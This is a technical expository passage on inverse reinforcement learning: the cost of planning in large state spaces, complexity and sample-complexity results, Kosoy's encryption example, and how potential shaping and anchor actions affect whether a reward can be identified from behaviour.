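The phrase "for all possible initial states" is ambiguous. It could mean that the observer must solve the problem separately for each initial state, which would multiply the computation by the number of initial states. It could also mean that solving the problem once covers every initial state, whether or not the observer needs them all.

For value iteration, only the reading with a single solve is right. Each sweep updates every state, so the finished table contains the Q-values for all of them. If the agent starts on a different square, the observer looks up a different row, so a hundred starting squares still require only one solve. Most of the table goes unused, however. For a trajectory of 20 actions, the Boltzmann formula uses the Q-values of six actions in each of 20 states, or 120 numbers, while the table for the maze has 122,880.

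A planner that searches forward from a known state instead looks at the states one action away, then at the states beyond those, and stops when it reaches the goal. In the maze this is enough to compute Q-values, because the only reward is 1 for taking the gem. An action that leaves d more actions to go has a Q-value of γᵈ, so the observer needs only the length of the shortest route. Each search gives an answer for one starting state. Planning from every possible start would multiply the computation by the number of starting states, but an observer who can see where the agent is doesn't need to do that. Scoring the agent's actions does take more than one search, since the observer also needs the distance to the gem after each action the agent could have taken and didn't. In the maze this means up to six searches per observed action, many of which overlap.

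The more states a search can ignore, the more computation it saves. Knowing the starting state rules some out. For example, an agent that starts with no keys can never have opened more doors than it has picked up keys, since each key opens only one door. This removes only about a third of the maze's 20,480 states. A good estimate of the remaining distance saves more, because it steers the search towards the goal and lets it skip most of the states it could reach.

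Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested both kinds of planner on a simulated network in which an attacker may be pursuing any of 20 goals on up to ten servers. The network has about 10³⁰ states. Their own method, which plans by guided search, visited about 13,000 of them and usually identified the goal. They also ran Bayesian IRL with a form of value iteration that updates one randomly chosen state at a time. After 250,000 updates, each of the 20 goals still had its starting probability of 0.05. They then supplied this method in advance with the states the attacker would visit and concentrated 10,000 updates on those states. This version ranked the true goal first in 94% of cases after a quarter of the attacker's actions. No real observer could have that information, but the result shows how few of the 10³⁰ states mattered.

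In both the maze and the network, every action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, a planner has to account for every possible outcome, and the number of states it must consider grows quickly. A search with a poor estimate of the remaining distance may also visit most of the states within reach. So the premise is true of value iteration, which covers every state as a side effect, but false of a search from a known state, at least when the search has a good estimate of the remaining distance.

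Michini and How, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite at this point, object to a different use of the whole state space. The sampler tries to infer a reward for every state, including states far from anything the expert did. Changing the reward of such a state barely affects the likelihood, so the sampler accepts nearly every change and the estimate keeps drifting. They instead propose changes mainly to the rewards of states similar to those the expert visited. Their version still runs value iteration on the full MDP for every proposal, although the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) summarises it as leaving part of the state space out of the inference, which could suggest that it plans over fewer states. In the 225-state grid, it needed about a tenth as many proposals once Michini had also adjusted the sampler to favour probable rewards more strongly over the run.

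### The cost of one solve

The remaining premise is that solving an MDP once takes a lot of computation. Arora and Doshi explain that this depends on whether the problem's size is measured in states or in the variables that describe a state. The time needed is polynomial in the number of states, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. For one sweep of value iteration in a world where each action has only one possible outcome, the power is one, so doubling the number of states doubles the time. But the number of states is exponential in the number of variables, and each additional on-or-off variable doubles it.

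Consider a robot on a 10 by 10 grid, in a building with ten such features:

- There are 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 states.
- With four actions, each with a certain outcome, one sweep makes 409,600 updates.
- With γ = 0.9, a thousandfold reduction in error takes 66 sweeps, because 0.9⁶⁶ is just under 0.001.
- One reward therefore takes about 27 million updates.
- A sampler that tries 10,000 rewards needs about 2.7 × 10¹¹ updates.

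Kang's error bound for the soft Bellman equation has the same form, so solving that equation takes the same number of sweeps. The table below shows how the running time changes as the building gains features, for a program that makes a hundred million updates per second.

| On/off features | States | Time for one reward | Time for 10,000 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁵ | 0.3 seconds | 45 minutes |
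| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 4.6 minutes | 32 days |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 days | 90 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 10 million years | 100 billion years |

Going from 10 to 30 binary features multiplies the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million. With 30 features, storing one eight-byte number per state takes about 8.6 gigabytes of memory.

Nothing else in the calculation affects the work as much as the number of features. Planning for a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, takes 688 sweeps instead of 66. That is about ten times the work, equivalent to adding between three and four features. Trying 10,000 rewards instead of one is equivalent to adding about 13. If each candidate reward is a single goal, as in the maze, the planner can work backwards from the goal and find every distance in one pass instead of 66 sweeps, which offsets the work of adding about six features.

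Michini's grid makes the same comparison from the other end. It has 225 states, four actions and γ = 0.93, so a thousandfold reduction in error takes 96 sweeps, or 86,400 updates. The sampler's 600 solves add up to about 52 million updates, roughly as many as two solves of the 102,400-state grid. (Each update in Michini's grid is somewhat slower, because moves there have random outcomes.)

An observer can divide continuous variables into intervals and treat the result as an ordinary MDP, but the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has 14 variables. Dividing each into ten intervals, which is coarse for an angle, gives 10¹⁴ states.

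The experiments of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cover both ends of this range. In a taxi problem with 125 states and three goals, value iteration for all the goals took about two seconds, less than their own method needed to get started. In the maze, with about 100,000 states, value iteration ran for 55 minutes and still gave each gem a probability of one third. By the count above, a state space of this size should take well under a second per goal, so the maze result doesn't show intractability. The run made 250,000 updates, or about two and a half per state. Value spreads back from the gem one action at a time, so this was far too few updates to reach states 20 actions away. Each update also took more than a millisecond, probably because the program represented each state as a set of logical facts instead of an entry in an array. A faster program with a larger allowance of updates could have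 solved the maze, but no such program could have covered the 10³⁰ states of the computer network.

### Slow and intractable

For a planner that visits every state, the number of variables makes the problem intractable. The numbers of candidates, sweeps and actions each multiply the computation, but an engineer can limit the effect of all three. Using a gradient instead of a sampler might reduce the computation by a factor of several hundred. An observer with a fixed list of candidates can also divide it among many computers, which is harder with a sampler because each proposal depends on the last. But adding ten on/off features multiplies the number of states by about a thousand, enough to cancel a thousandfold reduction in computation.

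When the planner does not visit every state, planning can be feasible though approximate, and repeating it takes up most of the computing time. An Atari screen can show far more images than any table could hold, yet a neural network can learn to play many of the games well in a matter of hours, because it generalises from the screens it has seen to similar ones. At ten hours per reward, 100,000 samples would take more than 110 years. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) call repeating hours of training thousands of times "completely untenable". That is true with present methods, but the total time falls in proportion to the speed of the planner, so a planner a hundred times faster would bring the 110 years down to about one. Brown and Niekum reduced the time much further by scoring rewards with people's rankings of demonstrations instead of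 optimal values, which let them draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

The argument is therefore strongest against methods that plan exactly over a full table in a world described by many variables. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' result on the computer network shows that inference can still be possible in a large state space, since a guided search needed only a tiny fraction of the states. Whether searching a small fraction is enough depends on the structure of the problem, and some planning problems have no known shortcut.

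## Whether inferring a reward is harder than planning

Inferring a reward might be easy even when planning is hard, because the agent has already found a good plan and the observer only has to explain it. Inference could also be hard when planning is easy, if behaviour revealed the reward but extracting it took enormous computing power. Much depends on how difficulty is measured, since a problem can be easy by one measure and hard by another. The counts of updates in the last section measure how many operations one method takes on one problem. Worst-case complexity describes how fast the running time of any method must grow with problem size, on the hardest problems of each size. Sample complexity is the amount of behaviour and other data the observer needs, however long it takes to process.

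### Planning with and without a list of states

Complexity theory measures a problem's size by the length of its description. If the description of an MDP lists every state and every transition probability, planning can be written as a linear program, as Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*. The program has one unknown per state, the optimal value, and one inequality per state and action, which keeps that value at least as high as what the action would yield. Known algorithms solve such programs in time polynomial in the number of states, actions and digits in the inputs. In 1995, no known algorithm for general MDPs avoided the dependence on digits, but some did for MDPs in which every action has only one possible outcome. *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) later showed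 that the simplex method, the usual way of solving linear programs in practice, also avoids it for these MDPs.

An algorithm's worst-case running time can depend on small details of its design. Ordinary policy iteration, which improves the action in every state at once, takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. Littman and colleagues describe a family of problems on which a version that changes the action in one state at a time takes exponential time. With 40 states, it steps through 2¹⁸ = 262,144 policies, although its first and last policies differ in only one state.

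*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that the forward problem is P-complete when the states are listed explicitly. A very fast parallel algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem solvable in polynomial time, which most researchers doubt is possible. Fast parallel algorithms do exist when each action has only one possible outcome, as in the maze. When the agent cannot see the whole state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, making it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe that some of those problems need exponential time.

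Large problems are usually described instead by a short set of variables and rules, so they face the exponential growth described in the last section. Better algorithms are unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. Suppose an agent walks past 60 switches, turns each one on or off, and arrives at a vault. The vault opens only if the switches meet a list of conditions such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 40 is on". The description fits on a few pages, but deciding whether the agent can open the vault is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for SAT would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody has found one.

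The vault example also shows when inferring a reward is easier than planning. An observer who assumes that the agent chooses perfectly may try to infer whether it wants the vault's contents. If the agent opens the vault, the observer only has to check the conditions to see that the behaviour fits. If the agent leaves it shut, the observer has to work out whether any combination of settings would have opened it, which is the same problem the agent faces. If one would have, the agent did not want the contents, and if none would have, the observer learns nothing from the failure. Under the Boltzmann model, even a successful agent's behaviour is hard to score, because the probability of each setting depends on whether the opposite setting could also have led to an open vault.

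### A reward hidden by encryption

Planning and inference are both hard in the vault, but Vanessa Kosoy's forum post *IRL is hard* (2016) constructs an environment in which only inference is hard. The post assumes that public-key cryptography is secure, so that anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it efficiently. The agent's best strategy, the environment and the reward all take only polynomial time to compute, but one bit of the reward is unknown. No polynomial-time observer who watches the agent and then takes over its role can do appreciably better than one who ignores the agent and guesses.

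A one-bit version, simpler than Kosoy's, shows how this can happen. Call the agent the teacher. In each episode:

1. The environment creates a pair of keys and posts the public one.
2. The teacher tosses a coin to choose a secret bit, encrypts it and posts the result.
3. The environment decrypts the secret and tosses a coin of its own. It posts the outcome of its toss unchanged if the secret is 0, and flipped if the secret is 1.
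4. The teacher knows the secret, so it can undo the flip and recover the toss. If its reward bit is 0, it earns 1 for replying with the toss. If its reward bit is 1, it earns 1 for replying with the opposite.

The observer sees the bit that the environment posts and the teacher's reply. These match exactly when the secret equals the reward bit. The secret is a coin toss, so they match half the time whichever reward the teacher has, and watching a million episodes is no better than watching one. When the observer takes over, it can choose its own secret and recover the toss, but it has to guess whether to flip the reply. (The encryption must mix in fresh random digits. Otherwise the observer could encrypt 0 and 1 and see which result matched.)

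An observer with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and learn the reward bit from a single episode, so the sample complexity is as low as possible and all the difficulty is computational. This is consistent with the polynomial-time results for listed states, since a list of every possible key would be exponentially long. The observer also sees less than IRL usually assumes, because part of the state is hidden in the teacher's memory. An observer who could see the secret could easily learn the reward bit.

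Kosoy's full version uses longer messages, two pairs of keys and an adversary whose reward is minus the teacher's. In the one-bit version, the teacher could choose 0 as its secret every time without losing anything, and an observer who knew this could work out the reward. The adversary punishes predictable choices, so the teacher has to choose at random to avoid a loss. A patient teacher who wanted the observer to understand might accept the punishment to send a signal, but Kosoy doubts that people could do this reliably, since they would have to watch the observer and adapt their signals to it.

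Several commenters thought the result was more about hostile environments than about IRL. One found it unsurprising that an environment hostile to the learner can stop it from learning. Another argued that computational hardness rarely stops anyone in practice unless somebody designed the problem to be hard, as cryptographers do. Programs solve many useful SAT problems, and approximate solutions to the travelling salesman problem are good enough for most purposes.

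Kosoy replied that hostility alone does not prevent learning, because some algorithms cope with an adversary by choosing at random. Hard cases also need not be specially built, since Impagliazzo and Levin showed that if cryptography is possible, some NP-complete problems are hard on average, even for instances drawn almost uniformly. Kosoy challenged the critics to define a natural class of environments that excludes such cases but is rich enough to contain other agents. Kosoy expected a typical environment to let an observer learn some, but not all, of what matters about the reward.

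The average-case result does not settle the question, because nobody has shown that everyday behavior, such as walking to the fridge, resembles a random instance of an NP-complete problem. The construction does imply that, if the cryptography is secure, no polynomial-time observer can succeed in every polynomial-time environment by passive watching alone. Any general guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the environment or the agent, or a way for the observer to do more than watch.

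Kosoy proposes letting the observer secretly swap places with the teacher. Suppose the environment in the one-bit version also shows a green light after a correct reply and a red one after a mistake. If the light can depend on who is playing, it could be green for every reply the observer gives. If it can't, the observer can take over for one episode, reply as a teacher with reward bit 0 would, and see from the light whether the reply was correct. More generally, Kosoy suggests that the observer could switch at random between imitating each possible teacher, handing control to the real one, and acting on its best guess, and compare how the environment responds.

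The original post only sketches this idea. A later one, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves a guarantee for an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor who knows both the environment and the reward. In Kosoy's summary, the agent's total loss over n steps grows no faster than n^(2/3), so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof needs strong assumptions about the advisor, who must be more likely to choose the best action than any other. It also ignores computational limits, so it does not provide the polynomial-time method hoped for in the first post.

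### Why people might infer goals quickly anyway

People usually guess within moments what someone is doing, which needs explaining if the general problem is intractable. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013) uses NP-hardness and fixed-parameter tractability to study this puzzle for Bayesian inverse planning, the kind of model that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested with the moving dot. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as SAT. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of its running time depends only on some parameter k, as in 2ᵏ × n², where n is the size of the whole problem. It can then be quick to solve even when n is large, provided k is small.

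The number of objects an agent might want is one such parameter when the states are listed. If every non-empty combination of m objects is a possible goal, there are 2ᵐ − 1 goals, and planning for each takes polynomial time. Three objects give only seven goals, so inference is feasible even in a large world, but thirty give about a billion, which makes it slow even in a small one. On this view, people would infer goals quickly because everyday situations keep the important parameter small. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) make the same kind of argument about communication, where they look for situational constraints that make the task tractable and treat them as possible explanations of its speed.

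An explanation like this has to rely on the right constraint. A short list of possible goals doesn't help with the vault, because the observer must solve a SAT problem to evaluate even one of them. The observer would instead need a limit on the planning problem, such as having only a few switches that matter.

### How much data the observer needs

Researchers who study sample complexity often ask the observer to find every reward that fits, since the all-zero reward makes finding just one trivial. The feasible reward set contains all the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. For episodes of H steps without discounting, it has an explicit formula, which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take from earlier work:

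$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{expert never takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h\}$$

Here h is the step, V is any table of numbers that is zero after the last step, and A is any table of numbers that are zero or more. The indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Each choice of V and A gives a reward that makes the expert optimal. V becomes the value of each state under that reward, and A becomes the loss from taking an action the expert avoids. (Changing V alone is potential shaping, which alters the rewards but not the behaviour.)

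In the two-door example, let V be 1 before the choice and after opening the left door, and 0 after opening the right door. The expert opens the left door, so the reward for opening it is 1 − 1 = 0. The reward for opening the right door is 1 − 0 − A, which is also 0 when A = 1, as in the original problem. When A = 0.2, the agent earns 0.8 for opening the right door but still prefers the left one. Computing these rewards requires only arithmetic, not a search for an optimal policy.

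The observer does need to know the transition probabilities and which actions the expert takes. Metelli and colleagues let the observer pick any state, action and step, and receive a random next state together with the expert's action. They measure accuracy by the worst mismatch between the true and estimated sets: every reward in either set must have a partner in the other that differs by at most ε in every entry. With S states, A actions and a permitted failure probability δ, they prove that some problems require a number of samples of at least order

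$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

Sampling every combination equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H². The S in the brackets appears because the set contains a reward for every possible V, so the estimated probabilities must be accurate for every V at once.

The lower bound applies to an observer who already knows the expert's policy, so all of these samples are used to learn the transitions. An observer with a complete map of the maze would need none of them. The bound therefore measures something different from the computation in the intractability argument, which planning requires even when the observer knows every transition.

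Restricting the rewards can make it harder to estimate the set of rewards consistent with the expert's behavior. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and the expert chooses between two actions that each lead to one of two final states, "good" or "bad". The action the expert avoids leads to each state with probability one half. If the action it takes leads to "good" slightly more than half the time, "good" must be worth at least as much as "bad". If that action leads to "good" slightly less than half the time, "good" can be worth at most as much as "bad". A tiny error in the estimated probability can therefore produce a very different set of rewards. This problem does not arise when rewards may also depend on the action and the step.

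Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study an observer who can use only recorded episodes. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's actions by counting, puts them into the formula above, and subtracts a penalty where data are scarce. The penalty keeps the estimated reward from exceeding the true one, so a planner that later uses the estimate is not led to choose actions that look good only because of estimation error.

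For the whole feasible set and small ε, the algorithm needs at most on the order of H⁴S²C/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the average error in the value of a chosen policy over the states it visits. C measures how well the recorded behaviour covers that policy's states and actions, and is 1 when the recorded behaviour follows the same policy. Apart from one factor of S, this bound is similar to the number of episodes standard reinforcement learning needs to find a good policy from recorded data when the rewards are known. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning in this sense.

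That comparison is reassuring about IRL, but the numbers are large for both problems. The same paper also proves that some IRL problems need at least order H²SC·min(S, A)/ε² episodes. For a world with the maze's 20,480 states and six actions, with episodes of 20 steps, C = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about five billion episodes, up to a constant factor. If the observer can also explore the world and ask for the expert's choice along the way, order H⁴S²A/ε² episodes are enough, but the theorem applies only when ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. Even with ten steps, ten states and two actions, ε would have to be at most about 10⁻¹⁷.

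The recorded-data algorithm also runs in polynomial time, because it uses the formula and never solves the forward problem. This works because the algorithm assumes a perfect expert, so only the set of actions the expert ever takes matters. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action with nonzero probability, so given enough data, the formula would treat all of its actions as optimal and return only rewards under which the choice of action makes no difference.

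Polynomial time in S is also of little use when S is 10³⁰. In *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities and the reward are linear in d known features of the state and action. Even with this structure, learning the feasible set requires a number of expert observations that grows at least in proportion to S, because knowing the transition probabilities does not reveal what the expert would do in a state where nobody has observed it.

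They therefore replace the feasible set with a graded test. Let J*(r) be the best expected return under reward r, and J_E(r) the expert's expected return under the same reward. The difference J*(r) − J_E(r) is the return the expert would be losing if r were its true reward. Suppose an expert values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and vegetable soup at −1, and always eats the muffin. A candidate reward that values the muffin at 0.99, the cake at 1 and the soup at −1 gives a difference of 0.01. One that values the muffin and the cake at −1 and the soup at 1 gives a difference of 2. The feasible set excludes both, although the first is nearly right. However, the graded test can also give a small difference for a reward that is badly wrong. A candidate that values the muffin at 0.99, the cake at −1 and the soup at 1 also gives 0.01, and the expert's behaviour can't rule it out because the expert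 only ever eats muffins.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates this difference in a linear MDP using on the order of H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² expert episodes and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of its own exploration, ignoring other logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on S. But J*(r) is the solution to a forward problem, so the algorithm must plan again for every candidate reward it tests. In a linear MDP it can plan with the d features instead of a table of states, though Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that assuming linearity is too strong for many real problems.

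## What behaviour can reveal with unlimited computation

Suppose an observer has unlimited computing power and has watched an agent for so long that it knows the exact probability of every action in every state. It also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the agent's reliability α. This observer could solve any MDP immediately, but it could not work out the agent's reward. The approximations in later sections should be judged against what this observer can infer, because they cannot lose information that the behaviour never contained.

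### Potential shaping

Take any reward r and choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential. Potential shaping changes the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

The agent receives the potential of the state it is in and gives up the discounted potential of the state it moves to. Kang gives a short proof that this leaves soft-optimal behaviour unchanged:

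1. Write V(s) for the log-sum-exp of the soft Q-values in state s, which is (1/α) log Σ exp(αQ(s, a)). Adding a number to every Q-value in a state adds the same number to V.
2. Guess that the soft Q-values under the new reward are Q(s, a) + Φ(s). The new state values are then V(s) + Φ(s).
3. Put the guess into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation. The two terms in γE[Φ(s′)] cancel, which leaves r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] + Φ(s), or Q(s, a) + Φ(s). The guess therefore solves the equation, and the equation has only one solution.
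4. The new action probabilities are proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)) × exp(αΦ(s)). The second factor is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels.

The proof also covers ordinary Q-values, because adding a number to every Q-value in a state raises the maximum by that number too.

The converse is also true: if two rewards produce the same behaviour in the same environment, they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a version for agents that earn a bonus for randomness. Writing π(a | s) for the agent's choice probabilities, the Boltzmann formula says that log π(a | s) = α(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Substituting r + γE[V] for Q and rearranging gives

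$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

If two rewards fit the same behaviour, subtracting one equation from the other removes the logarithm and shows that the rewards differ by potential shaping, with Φ equal to the difference between their state values. Cao and colleagues also prove that for every possible table of state values V, exactly one reward fits the behaviour.

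Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards. For the 20,480-state maze with six actions, behaviour provides 102,400 independent numbers for finding 122,880 rewards.

A perfect expert reveals even less, because in the formula for the feasible reward set, the loss from each action the expert avoids could be any number from zero upwards. A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals the size of these losses, because it makes mistakes with larger losses less often. However, the observer can only measure the losses relative to α, so setting α = 1 is a choice of units.

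### Two rewards for the same agent

Consider an agent that moves between two rooms, A and B, joined by a door. In each room it can stay or switch, and its moves always succeed. Let γ = 0.5 and α = 1. The agent switches with probability 0.75 in A and 0.5 in B. Here are two rewards that might explain this:

| | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 0 | ln 6 | 0 | −ln 2 |
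| Table 2 | ln 0.25 | ln 0.75 | ln 0.5 | ln 0.5 |

Under table 1, the state values are V(A) = ln 16 and V(B) = ln 4. In A, staying has Q-value 0 + ½ ln 16 = ln 4, and switching has Q-value ln 6 + ½ ln 4 = ln 12. Their exponentials, 4 and 12, add up to 16, which is consistent with V(A) = ln 16. The agent therefore switches with probability 12/16 = 0.75. In B, staying has Q-value ½ ln 4 = ln 2, and switching has Q-value −ln 2 + ½ ln 16 = ln 2. These are equal, so the agent switches half the time.

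In table 2, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. Both state values are then zero, so each Q-value equals the immediate reward. The exponentials of the Q-values are therefore the choice probabilities, which add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, as required. The same method works for any behaviour in any environment, provided every action has some chance of being chosen. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this reward the trivial solution, because finding it requires only copying the agent's choice probabilities.

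If the door is blocked from A's side, an agent that tries to switch in A stays in A. Both actions there then lead to the same place, so they differ only in their immediate rewards. Under table 1, the reward for switching is ln 6 higher than for staying, so the agent switches with probability 6/7, or about 0.86. Under table 2, the difference is ln 3 and the probability is still 3/4. The predictions for B now differ too. Under table 1, the probability of switching there rises from 0.5 to 0.59, because an agent in A can now keep collecting ln 6 without leaving. Under table 2, it stays at 0.5, because the future is worth nothing in that table and so no change to the environment could alter the behaviour it predicts.

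The disagreement comes from the shaping that turns table 2 into table 1, with potentials Φ(A) = ln 16 and Φ(B) = ln 4. For switching in A, the shaping adds ln 16 − ½ ln 4 = ln 8, which is correct when the agent moves to B. With the door blocked, the agent stays in A, and the correct amount would be ln 16 − ½ ln 16 = ln 4. The extra ln 2 doubles the odds of switching, which are 3 to 1 under table 2 and 6 to 1 under table 1. As Cao and colleagues explain, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping is harmless under any transitions if the extra reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. In a table of rewards for states and actions, the extra reward is fixed using the old destinations.

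Other fitting rewards give other predictions. In general, the odds of switching in A with the door blocked are

$$3\,\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,[V(A) - V(B)]\right)$$

where V(A) and V(B) are the state values with the door open. Behaviour with the door open puts no limit on this difference, so every probability strictly between 0 and 1 is possible. The observer could watch for ever and still know nothing about what the agent would do with the door blocked, unless it assumed something more about the reward.

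Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) in which a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk from demonstrations, and the experimenters then disabled two of its legs. The behaviour it had learned by a standard imitation method was useless with the new body. A method that tries to separate the reward from a shaping term gave it a reward from which it learned to crawl. That method is guaranteed to work only if the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends only on the state.

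### When any fitting reward will do

For comparing policies in the original environment, the choice between table 1 and table 2 makes no difference. Over a whole trajectory, the shaping terms add up to

$$[\Phi(s_0) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma[\Phi(s_1) - \gamma\Phi(s_2)] + \cdots = \Phi(s_0)$$

In the return, the shaping terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount and preserves the differences between policies. Starting from A, always staying has a return of 0 under table 1 and −2.77 under table 2. Always switching has a return of 1.93 under table 1 and −0.85 under table 2, so it is better by 1.93 under both tables. An assistant that takes over a task in the same environment can therefore rank its options correctly with any reward that fits.

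The observer can also predict how the agent will respond to some changes in its rewards. Suppose the agent receives an extra reward of 1 whenever it switches in A, with the door open. Adding this bonus to both tables leaves the difference between them unchanged. That difference is still potential shaping, so both tables predict the same new behaviour. The observer could not reliably predict the response to halving only the reward for switching, because the difference between the altered tables would no longer be potential shaping.

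Economists call predictions of this kind counterfactuals. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, stress that behaviour can determine some counterfactuals even when it does not determine the reward. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that behaviour determines only a narrow set of counterfactuals exactly, and study how far it can limit the range of possible answers for the rest.

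Predicting behaviour after a change in transitions or in the discount factor generally requires knowing which reward function in the set is correct. If the agent stopped caring about the future, so that γ = 0, it would switch with probability 0.86 in A and 0.33 in B under the rewards in table 1. Under those in table 2, the probabilities would stay at 0.75 and 0.5.

### Anchor actions and other normalisations

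The observer needs one additional fact per state to identify a single reward function. Economists usually assume they know the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. Table 1 gives the reward function that fits the behaviour when staying is the anchor action and has a reward of zero. The observer can compute the rewards of the other actions directly from the choice probabilities.

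Fixing the reward of one anchor action in each state is exactly enough to determine the whole reward. Suppose two rewards that fit the behaviour agree on the anchor action in every state. The potential Φ that separates them must satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s′)] in every state, where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. In the state where |Φ| is largest, it is therefore at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, Φ must be zero everywhere, so the two rewards are the same.

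Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction. That is true of behaviour in the original environment, since some reward with the chosen anchor always fits perfectly. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can give wrong predictions elsewhere. The two-room agent shows how much can depend on it:

| How the observer picks the reward | Reward for staying in A | Reward for switching in A | Chance of switching in A, door open | Chance of switching in A, door blocked |
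|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying pays 0 | 0 | 1.79 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Switching pays 0 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The two actions average 0 | −0.59 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Each action pays the log of its probability | −1.39 | −0.29 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The third row belongs to a broader family of normalisations in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. The observer chooses weights μ(a | s) that add up to one in each state, and a target g(s), and requires that

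$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s)$$

Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor. Equal weights and a target of zero make the rewards in each state average to zero. The weights can also come from data. If hospital records show how patients fared on average under standard care, a researcher can use the doctors' choice probabilities as the weights and the average outcomes as the targets. This avoids the difficulty of using an anchor action that the agent rarely takes.

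Some assumptions used to anchor the reward are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read serialised fiction, where a reader who gives up on a story then gets nothing from it and never returns. In Rust's bus model, replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage, which fixes the reward up to a constant. If worn engines fetched less as scrap, the estimated running costs would absorb some of the difference, and the model could still fit Zurcher's choices.

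Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the behaviour. In the two-room example, staying and switching would then give the same immediate reward, so only the values of the rooms could explain the agent's choices. Its preference for switching in A would mean that B is worth more than A, but its indifference in B would mean that they are worth the same, so no state-only reward fits. Even when one does, it may not be unique. An agent that has to move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step alternates between black and white squares whatever it does, so adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from that of every white one doesn't change its choices. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition on the transitions that rules out such cases.

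### More than one environment

Seeing the agent with the door blocked would remove most of the ambiguity. If it then switched in A with probability 6/7, the formula for the odds would give V(A) − V(B) = ln 4, as in table 1. The rewards would then be determined except for a constant added to all of them. This constant has no effect on behaviour in a problem that never ends, but it does in the maze, where a bonus for every step would give the agent a reason to delay taking the gem.

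Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, are enough in general if they differ in the right way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test that a computer can run. The reward is the same in both environments, so for every state and action,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log \pi_1 + V_1 - \gamma_1 E_1[V_1] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \pi_2 + V_2 - \gamma_2 E_2[V_2]$$

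Because the choice probabilities are known, the equations are linear in the 2n unknown state values. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when these equations have rank 2n − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom. The open and blocked doors give four equations in four unknowns, with rank 3, so they meet this condition. Two discount factors with the door open also meet it, because staying and switching lead to different rooms.

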